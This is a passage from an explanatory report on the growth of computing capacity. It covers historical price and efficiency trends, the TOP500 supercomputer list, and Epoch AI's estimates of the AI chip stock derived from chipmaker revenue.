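The 3% in the top row exaggerates the slowdown because one of the four scores, for single tasks with floating-point arithmetic, fell per dollar after 2015. The other three average 9%. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for AI and the pandemic's supply problems may have raised prices. GPU improvement slowed too, but it remained faster than CPU improvement throughout because GPU designers could still use extra transistors to increase performance when clock speeds stalled.

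### Computations per kilowatt-hour

Koomey built a similar record for energy efficiency by dividing the number of computations a machine performs in an hour at full load by the electricity it uses in that hour. He took most of the speeds from Nordhaus, and the power figures from old surveys and his own measurements of historical machines. From 1946 to 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.6 years, growing 54% a year. For PCs, the doubling time was 1.5 years (59% a year), the same as for performance per machine, which implies that a PC's power use at full load hardly changed.

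A single exponential fitted the sixty years of data very closely, with an R² of 0.98, but it hid a recent slowdown. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey re-examined the years after 2000 separately and found a doubling time of 2.6 years, or growth of 31% a year. He attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling. Because even a close fit can miss a slowdown, trend lines for AI chips, which often rest on only a few years of data, deserve some caution.

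Supercomputers have improved at a similar pace. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that between 2008 and 2023 the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years (35% a year) and their performance doubled every 1.85 years (45% a year). The difference implies that their power use rose by about 7% a year.

### AI chips per dollar and per watt

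Until recently, Epoch AI used a rule of thumb that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, now gives 49% a year since 2023. The new figure covers all the chips sold in a quarter:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

Chips that sell in large numbers count for more. Performance is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars.

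The 49% is an average over a very uneven period. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%, but it doesn't account for the effect of choosing different years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. A longer comparison supports the 49% figure, though it uses only one pair of chips. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is also growth of 49% a year.

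The mix of suppliers also affects measured performance per dollar. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's large margin, but values Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay to have them made. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times. If the industry moved from Nvidia's chips to in-house ones, measured performance per dollar would rise even if no chip improved.

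Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs doubles about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40% a year. That is somewhat faster than the 31% Koomey found for computers after 2000 but slower than his 54% for the whole period since 1946. The 49% annual gain in AI hardware's performance per dollar is also well below Nordhaus's 90% for the years after 1980. Neither measure suggests that AI hardware is improving at a historically exceptional rate, although the AI figures use peak speeds and the older ones mostly use benchmarks.

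### Performance per unit and growth of the total

All these rates are per chip, per dollar or per watt. The growth of the total also depends on quantity:

growth factor of capacity = growth factor of quantity × growth factor of performance per unit

Multiplying the growth in performance per dollar by the growth in annual spending gives the growth in the capacity added each year. Total capacity follows with the delay described earlier. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year and spending by 1.7, annual additions grow by a factor of 1.3 × 1.7 ≈ 2.2. With the newer factor of 1.49 for performance per dollar, they grow by about 2.5, which matches the growth in sold capacity that Epoch AI reports. This match is only a rough check, because the 1.7 is based on the large cloud companies' total capital spending, which includes more than chip purchases.

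On those figures, higher spending accounts for 57% of the growth in additions, measured in logarithms, or two-thirds if performance per dollar grows by only 30%. The split varies from year to year. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, spending on AI chips rose by a factor of 1.63 between 2024 and 2025, from about $120 billion to $196 billion, while performance per dollar rose by a factor of 1.91. Performance per dollar contributed more than spending that year because buyers were switching to Blackwell chips.

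The growth in performance of the leading AI supercomputers can be broken down in several ways. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives all the rates below except the growth in performance per dollar, which is the 2.5-fold growth in total performance divided by the growth in cost.

| Quantity | Growth factor of quantity | Growth factor of performance per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
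| Hardware cost | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Power | 2.0 | 1.34 | 2.7 |

The products differ slightly because each rate comes from a separate fit. Each row accounts for all of the growth, so multiplying performance per chip by performance per dollar would count the same improvement twice. Performance per chip rose faster than performance per dollar because the chips also became more expensive.

The factor of 1.6 per chip is also partly due to leading supercomputers using the best chips available. Across AI chips in general, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites growth of 28% a year in 32-bit speed and 38% in 16-bit speed. Within a fixed number format, the typical AI chip has therefore improved more slowly than the 41% a year of Moore's law. AI capacity grows faster than Moore's law largely because companies buy many more chips, and partly because they buy the best ones and use shorter number formats.

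The world's general-purpose computing capacity had already outgrown Moore's law between 1986 and 2007, when it increased by 61% a year. That is faster than a doubling every two years, but about the same as the popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months.

The historical records are not fully consistent, however. If performance per computer grew 59% a year, as Koomey found for PCs, then 61% growth in total capacity implies that the number of computers grew only about 1% a year, during decades when hundreds of millions of people bought their first one. Nordhaus's prices are even harder to reconcile with 61% growth, since they would imply that world spending on computers fell by about 15% a year. Koomey and Nordhaus tracked new models without weighting them by sales, while Hilbert and López also counted slower devices such as early mobile phones. Hilbert and López's speeds for 2007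 may also be too low, as later work by Pinto and colleagues suggests.

Because of this conflict, any estimate of how much historical growth came from more machines and how much from better ones is approximate. If performance per unit doubled every two years in both cases, as in one version of Moore's law, the historical growth would have required 14% more machines each year, while 2.5-fold annual growth in the AI capacity added would require 77% more chips each year.

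## Counts of installed machines: early mainframes and the TOP500 list

Two types of sources count or list actual computers. American trade journals counted the mainframes in use around 1960. Computing was then a young industry growing from a small base, much as AI chips did recently. Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers using the same test.

### Mainframes when computing was new

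At the end of 1961, American manufacturers had 7,312 general-purpose computers installed, 3,570 with vacuum tubes and 3,742 with transistors. Computers and Automation's *Digital Computer Census* (1962) took these figures from a Diebold Group newsletter. Diebold listed 7,141 card calculators and similar machines separately. The magazine's own census for December 1962 lists 12,882 computers, but about 1,300 of them are models that Diebold had put with the calculators. Without those, the number of general-purpose computers rose 58% in a year, to about 11,570.

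A count gives every machine equal weight, although they differed greatly. In December 1962, customers had 3,850 of IBM's popular 1401s, which rented for an average of $2,500 a month. They had only 213 of its large 7090s, but these rented for $64,000 a month, so their total rent was higher.

*1955 computer survey in US* (Ciardiello, 2009) reports that IBM had 31 of its large 700-series computers and 80 of its smaller 650s installed in 1955. By December 1962, IBM had about 8,000 computers installed. The growth in these machines' capacity can be estimated by multiplying the growth in total rent by the growth in computing per dollar, since nobody ran the same benchmark on all of them.

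| IBM computers | 1955 | December 1962 | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines installed | 111 | 8,000 | 77% |
| Total monthly rent | $1.25 million | $54 million | 65% |

The 1962 rent is the total for all IBM models in the census. The 1955 rent assumes $30,000 a month for each 700-series machine and $4,000 for each 650, close to the census figures for the main models of both lines. Nordhaus found that computing per dollar grew by about 55% a year in this period. The capacity of IBM's installed machines would then have grown by a factor of 1.65 × 1.55, or about 2.6, a year.

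This is a rough estimate. If computing per dollar improved by only 30% a year, the factor falls to 2.1. IBM was also gaining on its competitors, so the whole industry grew more slowly than IBM, though probably not by much. Even if the other manufacturers together had as many machines as IBM in 1955, the total number of computers still grew by 69% a year.

Mainframe capacity probably grew two- to threefold a year in the late 1950s, about as fast as AI capacity is growing now, but the industry was much smaller. In 1962, customers were paying about $650 million a year to rent all of IBM's computers, or roughly $7 billion in today's money, while buyers spent about $196 billion on new AI chips in 2025.

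The early growth of 2.5-fold a year did not last. A 7090 could do about 230,000 additions a second, or 0.23 MIPS. If a dollar of rent bought as much speed on other machines as on a 7090, all the general-purpose computers in the 1962 census had a combined capacity of roughly 300 MIPS. Hilbert and López put the world's capacity in 1986, excluding pocket calculators, at about 180 million MIPS. These figures imply average growth of 74% a year from 1962 to 1986. The 1962 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but over 24 years an error that large would only change the growth rate to 58% or 92%. At 2.5-fold a year, capacity would have been thousands of times larger by 1986.

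### How the TOP500 measures speed

The TOP500 began in June 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Germany, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and its editors have published it twice a year ever since. They rank machines by their speed on High-Performance Linpack, a program that solves a system of n linear equations with n unknowns. The program eliminates the unknowns one after another, which takes about (2/3)n³ arithmetic operations, so:

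speed = (2/3)n³ / time taken

The operators of each machine choose the number of equations, n, and usually make it large enough to nearly fill the memory. With 20 million equations, the coefficients alone occupy 3.2 million gigabytes, and the calculation takes 5.3 × 10²¹ operations, or about an hour and a half at one exaflop/s (10¹⁸ operations per second).

The rules require 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 significant decimal digits. Each step of the elimination uses the results of earlier steps, so rounding errors can build up, as they can in many scientific simulations. The rules also forbid methods that reach the answer with fewer operations. A teraflop/s therefore means the same thing on the 1993 and 2026 lists, and few other measures of computing have stayed consistent for so long.

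Linpack scores are also measured, whereas most AI figures are based on peak speeds. The Chinese machine LineShine, which has led the list since June 2026, reaches 2.2 exaflop/s, or 80% of its theoretical peak. Aurora, an American machine in fourth place, reaches 51% of its peak. But Linpack makes most computers look faster than they are on many simulations, because it does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory and those simulations do very little. The list's editors publish a second benchmark, HPCG, to represent such simulations. LineShine reaches 0.022 exaflop/s on HPCG, 1% of its Linpack speed.

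The TOP500 list always has 500 places, so its total can grow only if the machines on it get faster. If twice as many organizations bought supercomputers of the same size, the total would not change. The total is therefore a good measure of how large and fast the biggest scientific computers have become, but a poor measure of the world's computing capacity. Supercomputers also made up only about 0.3% of that capacity in 2007.

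### Growth since 1993

The table gives the combined Linpack speed of all 500 machines. The figures from 2019 onward come from TOP500 (2019), TOP500 (2021), TOP500's *Highlights* (2025) and, for November 2026, *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) from the Russian trade publisher Открытые системы.

| List | Combined speed (petaflop/s) | Annual growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
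| June 1993 | 0.00117 | – |
| June 2008 | 11.7 | 85% |
| June 2013 | 223 | 80% |
| June 2019 | 1,560 | 38% |
| June 2021 | 2,790 | 34% |
| June 2025 | 13,840 | 49% |
| November 2026 | 19,570 | 28% |

The combined performance of the TOP500 list grew by an average of 84% a year for the first two decades and 40% a year since June 2013. The first rate is about double what Moore's law would imply, and the second almost matches it. The average for the whole period is 64%, close to the 61% that Hilbert and López found for general-purpose computers between 1986 and 2007, but growth was never steady at that rate. Even in the first two decades, the list's performance grew more slowly than AI capacity does now.

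Growth rates over a year or two mean little, because the ten fastest machines account for half of the TOP500 list's combined speed. In the six months to June 2026, the combined speed rose by 3.7 exaflop/s, of which LineShine contributed 2.2. In the next six months, the combined speed rose by only 0.8 exaflop/s.

Some of the jumps also reflect what owners choose to disclose. HPCwire (2019) reported that one or possibly two Chinese systems had run the benchmark but stayed off the list for political reasons. A single unlisted machine as fast as LineShine would have added almost 80% to the June 2021 total. The Next Platform (2025) notes that China's national laboratories boycott the list, as does the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois.

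### Why the list slowed down

Individual processors improved more slowly after Dennard scaling ended around 2004, but the combined speed of the TOP500 machines kept growing by about 80% a year until 2013. Builders compensated by putting more processors into each machine and by adding GPUs, which do more arithmetic per watt than CPUs. But switching from CPUs to GPUs brings a large gain only once, and adding processors takes more money and electricity.

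The machines at the top of the list show how much electricity mattered. Tianhe-2, the leader in June 2013, ran at 33.9 petaflop/s and drew 17.8 megawatts. Thirteen years later, LineShine was 65 times as fast and drew 42 megawatts. Speed thus grew by 38% a year, through annual growth of 29% in energy efficiency and 7% in power use. If the leading machine's speed had kept growing by 80% a year, it would now run at about 70 exaflop/s and, at LineShine's efficiency, need about 1,350 megawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Public laboratories could not pay for that, but AI companies have so far been willing to, and the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year.

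Owners also replace their machines less often. The slowest machine on the June 2019 list had ranked 406th six months earlier, so at least about 90 machines had dropped off in half a year. The same method gives a minimum of about 50 for June 2021. The Next Platform counted 45 new machines in November 2025, and a year later there were 27, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever by a wide margin. If every list replaced 90 machines, the average machine would stay for a little under three years. At 27 per list, it would stay for more than nine. Older machines are slower, so keeping them longer holds down the list's combined speed.

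Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the record low to AI data centers taking the new hardware. If so, the list is a small piece of evidence that AI growth comes partly at the expense of other computing. The timing only partly supports this explanation, because turnover had already fallen by about half between 2019 and 2021, before the surge in AI chip sales, and the overall slowdown began in 2013. Competition from AI is a more plausible cause of the drop from 45 new machines to 27 over the past year, though fewer owners may also be submitting results.

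### Why the list missed the AI build-up

From 2023 to 2025, the TOP500 total grew at an ordinary pace while additions of AI capacity increased several-fold. One reason is that neural networks have almost no use for 64-bit arithmetic, and chip designers have stopped giving it much space. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers requires combining 53 significant bits with 53 others, which takes 2,809 one-bit products. A common 8-bit format has 4 significant bits, so the same step takes 16. A great many 8-bit multipliers can therefore fit in the area of one 64-bit multiplier.

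Nvidia's specifications show the change in priorities. Successive generations of its AI chips have become slower at the 64-bit arithmetic that the TOP500 measures. The H100 can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, the newer B200 about 37 trillion, and the B300, which followed, a little over 1 trillion. In 8-bit arithmetic, however, the B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100.

The editors also publish results for HPL-MxP, a version of Linpack that does most of its arithmetic in lower-precision formats and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. SoftBank's CHIE-4, a cluster of B200s, is 24 times as fast on this test as on ordinary Linpack, whereas LineShine is 3.6 times as fast. This narrows LineShine's lead over CHIE-4 from a factor of 16 on ordinary Linpack to a factor of 2.4 on HPL-MxP. CHIE-4 ranks 21st on the official list and seventh on the HPL-MxP list.

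The larger gap comes from clusters whose owners never submit them to the list. Открытые системы cites an Epoch AI estimate that five American technology companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Microsoft's Eagle is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a large American cloud company. Such companies gain little from a Linpack run, which takes a cluster away from paying customers or from training and lets competitors see how large it is. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, one day of testing on 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million. National laboratories have more reason to take part because a high rank helps them justify public funding.

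Eagle's speed can be used to estimate how much computing capacity the TOP500 list leaves out. Judging by its core count, Eagle has about 14,400 H100s, so its Linpack speed is about 39 teraflop/s per chip. The world's companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If these all ran Linpack as fast as Eagle's chips do, they would reach about 780 exaflop/s, 40 times the combined speed of the November 2026 list. The true figure would be much lower, because many of those chips are newer Nvidia models with less 64-bit hardware, or Google TPUs, which have none. Even at a quarter of Eagle's rate, they would be ten times as fast as the 500 listed machines combined.

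## Estimates of the AI compute stock from chip sales

The TOP500 list misses most company clusters, but companies had to buy the chips for them, and chipmakers report their revenue. Epoch AI uses those reports to estimate how many AI chips each maker has sold since 2022 and the chips' total computing capacity. These estimates are the closest equivalent for AI to Hilbert and López's inventory.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

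Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total, so its figures matter most. The company does not regularly publish how many chips it sells. It does report its revenue from "compute" every quarter, which covers AI chips and servers but leaves out networking equipment. That revenue rose from about $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to turn it into capacity. For each chip model:

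capacity sold = (revenue from the model / price per chip) × (its peak 8-bit speed / peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

The breakdown of revenue by chip model comes mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For the quarter ending in April 2025, for example, they said the Blackwell generation made up nearly 70% of data center compute revenue. Chip prices come from press reports and analysts' estimates.

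By these estimates, Nvidia earned about $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025 from the B300, then its newest chip. At about $43,000 each, that is about 541,000 chips. A B300 can do 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents (H100e). The price is the least certain number in this calculation. Epoch AI's plausible range is $38,000 to $49,000, which would mean between 475,000 and 612,000 chips.

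Chip prices are uncertain partly because Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers, so part of its compute revenue comes from other components. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to account for this rather than trying to separate chip revenue from the rest.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave shipment figures that allow a direct check of these estimates. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. Huang's slide gave 6 million for Blackwell because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.

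| Nvidia chips shipped through October 2025 | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

In the last row, every Blackwell chip is assumed to count as 2.53 H100e. The errors in the first two rows partly cancel, leaving an error of 7% in the total, which is small for an estimate built from revenue and press reports. The figures for price agree less closely. Huang also said that Hopper had earned $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, whereas Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, or nearly $30,000 a chip. Huang may have been rounding, or some of that revenue may belong to servers, software or other chips.

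### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Google does not report what it spends on TPUs, but it buys them through the chip designer Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI chips. Epoch AI takes the 65–70% of this revenue that comes from custom processors and subtracts the share from Broadcom's other customers. This leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google in 2024.

The price of a TPU is harder to find, since Google is the only buyer in these years. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then adds Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. For the TPUv7, this method gives a price of about $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money. The difference hardly affected the total for 2025, because Google bought few TPUv7s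 that year, but it matters more as Google buys more of them.

The largest known error was in the count of Amazon's chips. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, based partly on satellite images of the data centers where Anthropic uses them. In February 2026, Amazon told investors that the number was just over 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure. A Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100, so the correction removed roughly 0.7 million H100e, or 4% of the world total.

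AMD reports its sales of AI chips and ordinary server processors together. It disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates the split for other periods from executives' comments. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts, whose counts for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI uses the higher number, which comes to about 530,000 H100e. Using the lower number would reduce the world total by only about 2%.

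Adding up each maker's sales gives the total capacity sold in a quarter. The table shows the third quarter of 2025. For Amazon, it uses half of Epoch AI's revised estimate of the company's chips for the second half of that year.

| Maker | Chips | Capacity (H100e) | H100e per chip | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,030,000 | 2,370,000 | 2.3 | $39.5 billion |
| Google | 780,000 | 800,000 | 1.0 | $3.6 billion |
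| Amazon | 325,000 | 220,000 | 0.7 | $1.3 billion |
| AMD | 115,000 | 200,000 | 1.8 | $2.1 billion |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 130,000 | 0.7 | $3.8 billion |
| Total | 2,450,000 | 3,720,000 | 1.5 | $50 billion |

Nvidia sold 42% of the chips but 64% of the capacity, so a simple count of chips would badly understate its share.

The count omits several chipmakers. One is the Chinese company Cambricon, which Epoch AI now tracks. It sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, but these amount to less than 30,000 H100e. Epoch AI does not track Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi line, or startups such as Cerebras and Groq. It believes the omitted makers' chips provide less than 10% of the world's AI capacity. Meta, for example, has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. The count also excludes gaming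 graphics cards, although some people run neural networks on them.

### Growth of the stock and of additions

Epoch AI has published several growth rates, and they measure different things.

| Estimate | Period | Annual growth factor | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips | 2019–2024 | 2.3 (2.2–2.5) | Stock |
| All makers | 2022–2025 | 3.3 (2.7–4.1) | Additions |
| All makers | 2023 | about 6 | Additions |
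| All makers | 2025 | 3 | Stock |
| All makers | 2025 | 2.7 | Additions |
| All makers | since 2024 | 2.5 | Additions |

The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals. Epoch AI presents the factor of 3.3 as the growth of total capacity, but calculated it by fitting a trend to the capacity sold in each quarter, so it measures growth in quarterly sales. The factor of 2.5, published in October 2026, measures the same quantity over a later period. The two figures are compatible because growth has slowed.

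Nvidia's quarterly sales of computing capacity grew unevenly. They rose only from 71,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2022 to 77,000 in the fourth. After the release of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy H100s, they reached 450,000 in the fourth quarter of 2023, almost six times as much as a year earlier. They then grew about 2.6-fold a year, to 2.4 million in the third quarter of 2025. A single trend line from 2022 averages these different growth rates.

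Another problem with the fit is that the data include Google's sales only from the end of 2022, and Amazon's, AMD's and Huawei's only from 2024, so adding these makers looks like growth. Epoch AI expects the effect to be minimal, saying that the other makers had less than 10% of production in early 2024. In its own table, however, Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for about a quarter of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024, or about a fifth after the correction for Amazon. A trend fitted to the table's complete quarters gives a growth factor of about 3.9 for all makers, but 3.3 for Nvidia alone, the only maker with records for the whole period.

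The published figure for all makers is also 3.3 rather than 3.9, probably because the fit included the last quarter of 2025, for which the table had only partial sales data. Adding the incomplete quarters at both ends lowers the result to about 3.4. The two errors roughly cancel, so 3.3 is still a fair summary of how fast additions grew from 2022 to 2025.

Epoch AI sees some signs that additions have slowed further since 2024, but these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but recorded no revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

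Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Google shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100e. That is 2.5 times the capacity shipped a year earlier, from almost the same number of chips, because Google had switched to more powerful models. The capacity of its shipments doubled between the second and third quarters alone, so a single quarter's figure can depend heavily on when a new chip becomes available.

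Cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so together these chips can do roughly 4 × 10²². If the stock tripled in 2025, about 13 million H100e were sold that year. If annual sales grow 2.5-fold again, makers would sell about 33 million H100e in 2026, bringing the total above 50 million. This is an extrapolation, though Google's shipments have kept pace with it so far.

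### The effect of starting the count in 2022

A running total of chip sales that starts at zero grows too fast at first because it leaves out everything sold earlier. For example, if the computing capacity sold each year has always been 2.5 times that of the year before, a total started in year 1 grows 3.5-fold in year 2, while the total including earlier sales grows 2.5-fold.

| Year | Additions | Running total | Growth of running total |
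|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 9.75 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 25.4 | 2.6 |

If additions had already been growing at this rate for many years, the true stock would grow 2.5-fold in each of these years. The distortion shrinks quickly, but it affects much of the record because the sales data cover only a few years.

An earlier Epoch AI estimate covers only Nvidia but goes back further than the sales data. It puts the capacity of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2022 at about 4.2 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, equivalent to 430,000 H100s. The sales data include none of these chips, so the next table adds them.

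| End of year | Running total (million H100e) | Growth | Including older Nvidia chips (million H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | – | 0.71 | – |
| 2023 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 2025 | 20 | 3.0 | 20.4 | 2.8 |

The correction reduces the average growth of the stock over the three years from 4.1-fold to 3.1-fold a year. Most of the difference is in 2023, when the uncorrected total appears to grow more than fivefold. The corrected figure for 2024 is still too high, because the chips that Amazon, AMD and Huawei sold before that year are missing from the total. The figure for 2025 is the most reliable, since by then the omitted chips were a small part of the total.

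Epoch AI found that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips (how quickly they can read data from their memory) has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2022, to 70 million terabytes per second. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so this equals the bandwidth of about 21 million H100s. The same distortion makes this growth look faster than the other estimates, because the figure is a running total of chips shipped since 2022. The uncorrected running total in H100e also grew 4.1-fold a year, so memory bandwidth has grown about as fast as peak speed.

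### How the older Nvidia estimate was made

Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia from 2019 to 2024 starts instead with a list of known AI clusters, which account for only about a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue. It assumes the rest of the revenue came from the same mix of chips, and scales up the known clusters to match the total. It then subtracts chips that have probably failed. By this method, the stock of Nvidia chips reached 3.9 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations per second at the end of 2024, equivalent to about 3.9 million H100s.

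The newer sales data give almost the same total. The older method assumes that chips enter use three months after they are sold, so its estimate should be compared with Nvidia's sales through September 2024. Those sales come to 3.45 million H100e, or 3.9 million with the 0.43 million from before 2022. The totals agree partly because both methods start from Nvidia's revenue, though they divide it among chip models differently.

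The estimates agree less well on when the growth happened. In the older series, Nvidia's stock grew only 1.7-fold in 2023, despite the rush to buy H100s, and 2.7-fold in 2024. The known clusters are probably a poor guide to which chips buyers received in any one quarter. The average growth of 2.3-fold a year from 2019 is more reliable than the figure for any single year.

### Retired chips and delays

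The estimates from sales data include every chip sold, with no allowance for retired chips. There is little evidence on how long AI chips last. In one study of a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, each chip went an average of 2.9 years between failures. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, it had 268 GPU failures on 16,384 H100s in 54 days, or about one failure per chip every nine years. Many failures can be repaired, so chips may last longer than either interval.

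These differences hardly affect the growth rate. In its older series, Epoch AI tried average chip lifetimes of three, five and nine years, and the stock grew 2.3-fold a year in every case. In a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than five years old make up about 1% of the capacity.

The delay between sale and use matters more for the level. It could mean that only 12 million to 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI bases its idea of a typical delay on CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025, but only weeks by late 2025. If others sped up too, running capacity grew slightly faster than sales in 2025. But CoreWeave's figures are measured from when the hardware arrives, and Nvidia may record a sale earlier, when a chip goes to a company that builds servers.

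### What H100-equivalents leave out

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the H100e an imperfect proxy because it compares only the peak speeds that manufacturers advertise. Nvidia's B200 and B300 both count as 2.53 H100e, although the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory and sells for roughly 15% more. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules, counts as only 0.15 H100e, but Chinese buyers paid about $12,000 for it, around half the price of an H100. They paid this much partly because they had few alternatives and partly because of the H20's memory speed, which the H100e doesn't count and which is at least as high as an H100's.

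Memory matters because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The arithmetic units often wait for that data. Large models also run on many chips at once, which have to exchange results. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's figure of 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference capacity, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit capacity, comes from this index.

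In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI models was "more than tripling each year". That is faster than the growth in peak speed, but it applies to one kind of work and depends on a model of how chips perform that work. Epoch AI also estimated that at the end of 2025, the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from one large open model, depending on how much text each request contained. Peak speed is a cruder measure, but it is easier to compare over many years because it doesn't depend on which model people run or how they use it.

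The choice of 8-bit numbers also affects the comparison between chips. Google's TPU v4 does about 275 trillion operations per second with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Its successor, the v5e, does about 197 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 394 trillion with 8-bit ones. The v5e is therefore more than 40% faster than the v4 by the H100e measure, but almost 30% slower on 16-bit work. For most chips the choice makes little difference, because their speed doubles when the number of bits halves. The H100e measure also does not count 4-bit arithmetic, which is much faster on Nvidia's newest chips than on the H100.

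### A cross-check from AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts individual machines instead of chip sales. It lists about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, mostly from company announcements, news reports and the TOP500. Each had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer of its time. Among the 57 systems that ranked in the world's ten fastest when they first ran, 16-bit performance grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7.

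This is close to the 2.3-fold growth of Nvidia's stock over almost the same years, but it measures the largest systems rather than the total stock. At the start of 2019, the leading system was Summit, an American government machine with 27,648 Nvidia chips and about 13% of all the AI capacity that Nvidia had sold. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus led with 200,000 chips and about 3% of Nvidia's total. The stock grew faster than the largest machine because companies were building many large clusters at once.

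The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. It also overrepresents government machines relative to company ones, because governments publish more. This probably lowers the dataset's growth rate slightly, since the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones only 1.9-fold. The coverage estimate comes from chip production and sales figures, so the dataset provides some check on the growth rate of capacity but not on the total.

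Changes in number format can add to the growth in computing performance. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.0-fold a year in the fastest format that each system's chips supported. The difference, about 11% a year, comes from the move to 8-bit arithmetic.

More recent data suggest that the largest sites are growing faster than before. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Only a handful of sites have been the largest in that time, so a delay in building one site could change the rate noticeably.

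### The years from 2012 to 2018

There is no reliable estimate of AI computing capacity before 2019, partly because few chips were built mainly for neural networks. The two graphics cards used for the 2012 image-recognition result were gaming cards, and many researchers kept using such cards for years. Counting gaming cards as AI chips would require knowing what their owners used them for.

Epoch AI's Nvidia series begins in 2012 but contains almost nothing before 2017. It shows the stock growing about ninefold in 2018, from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Much of that jump is probably due to the measure, because the series counts 16-bit operations and Volta chips were Nvidia's first with special circuits for multiplying grids of 16-bit numbers. The dates are also doubtful, since the series has Volta chips in use in early 2017, before Nvidia announced them that May.

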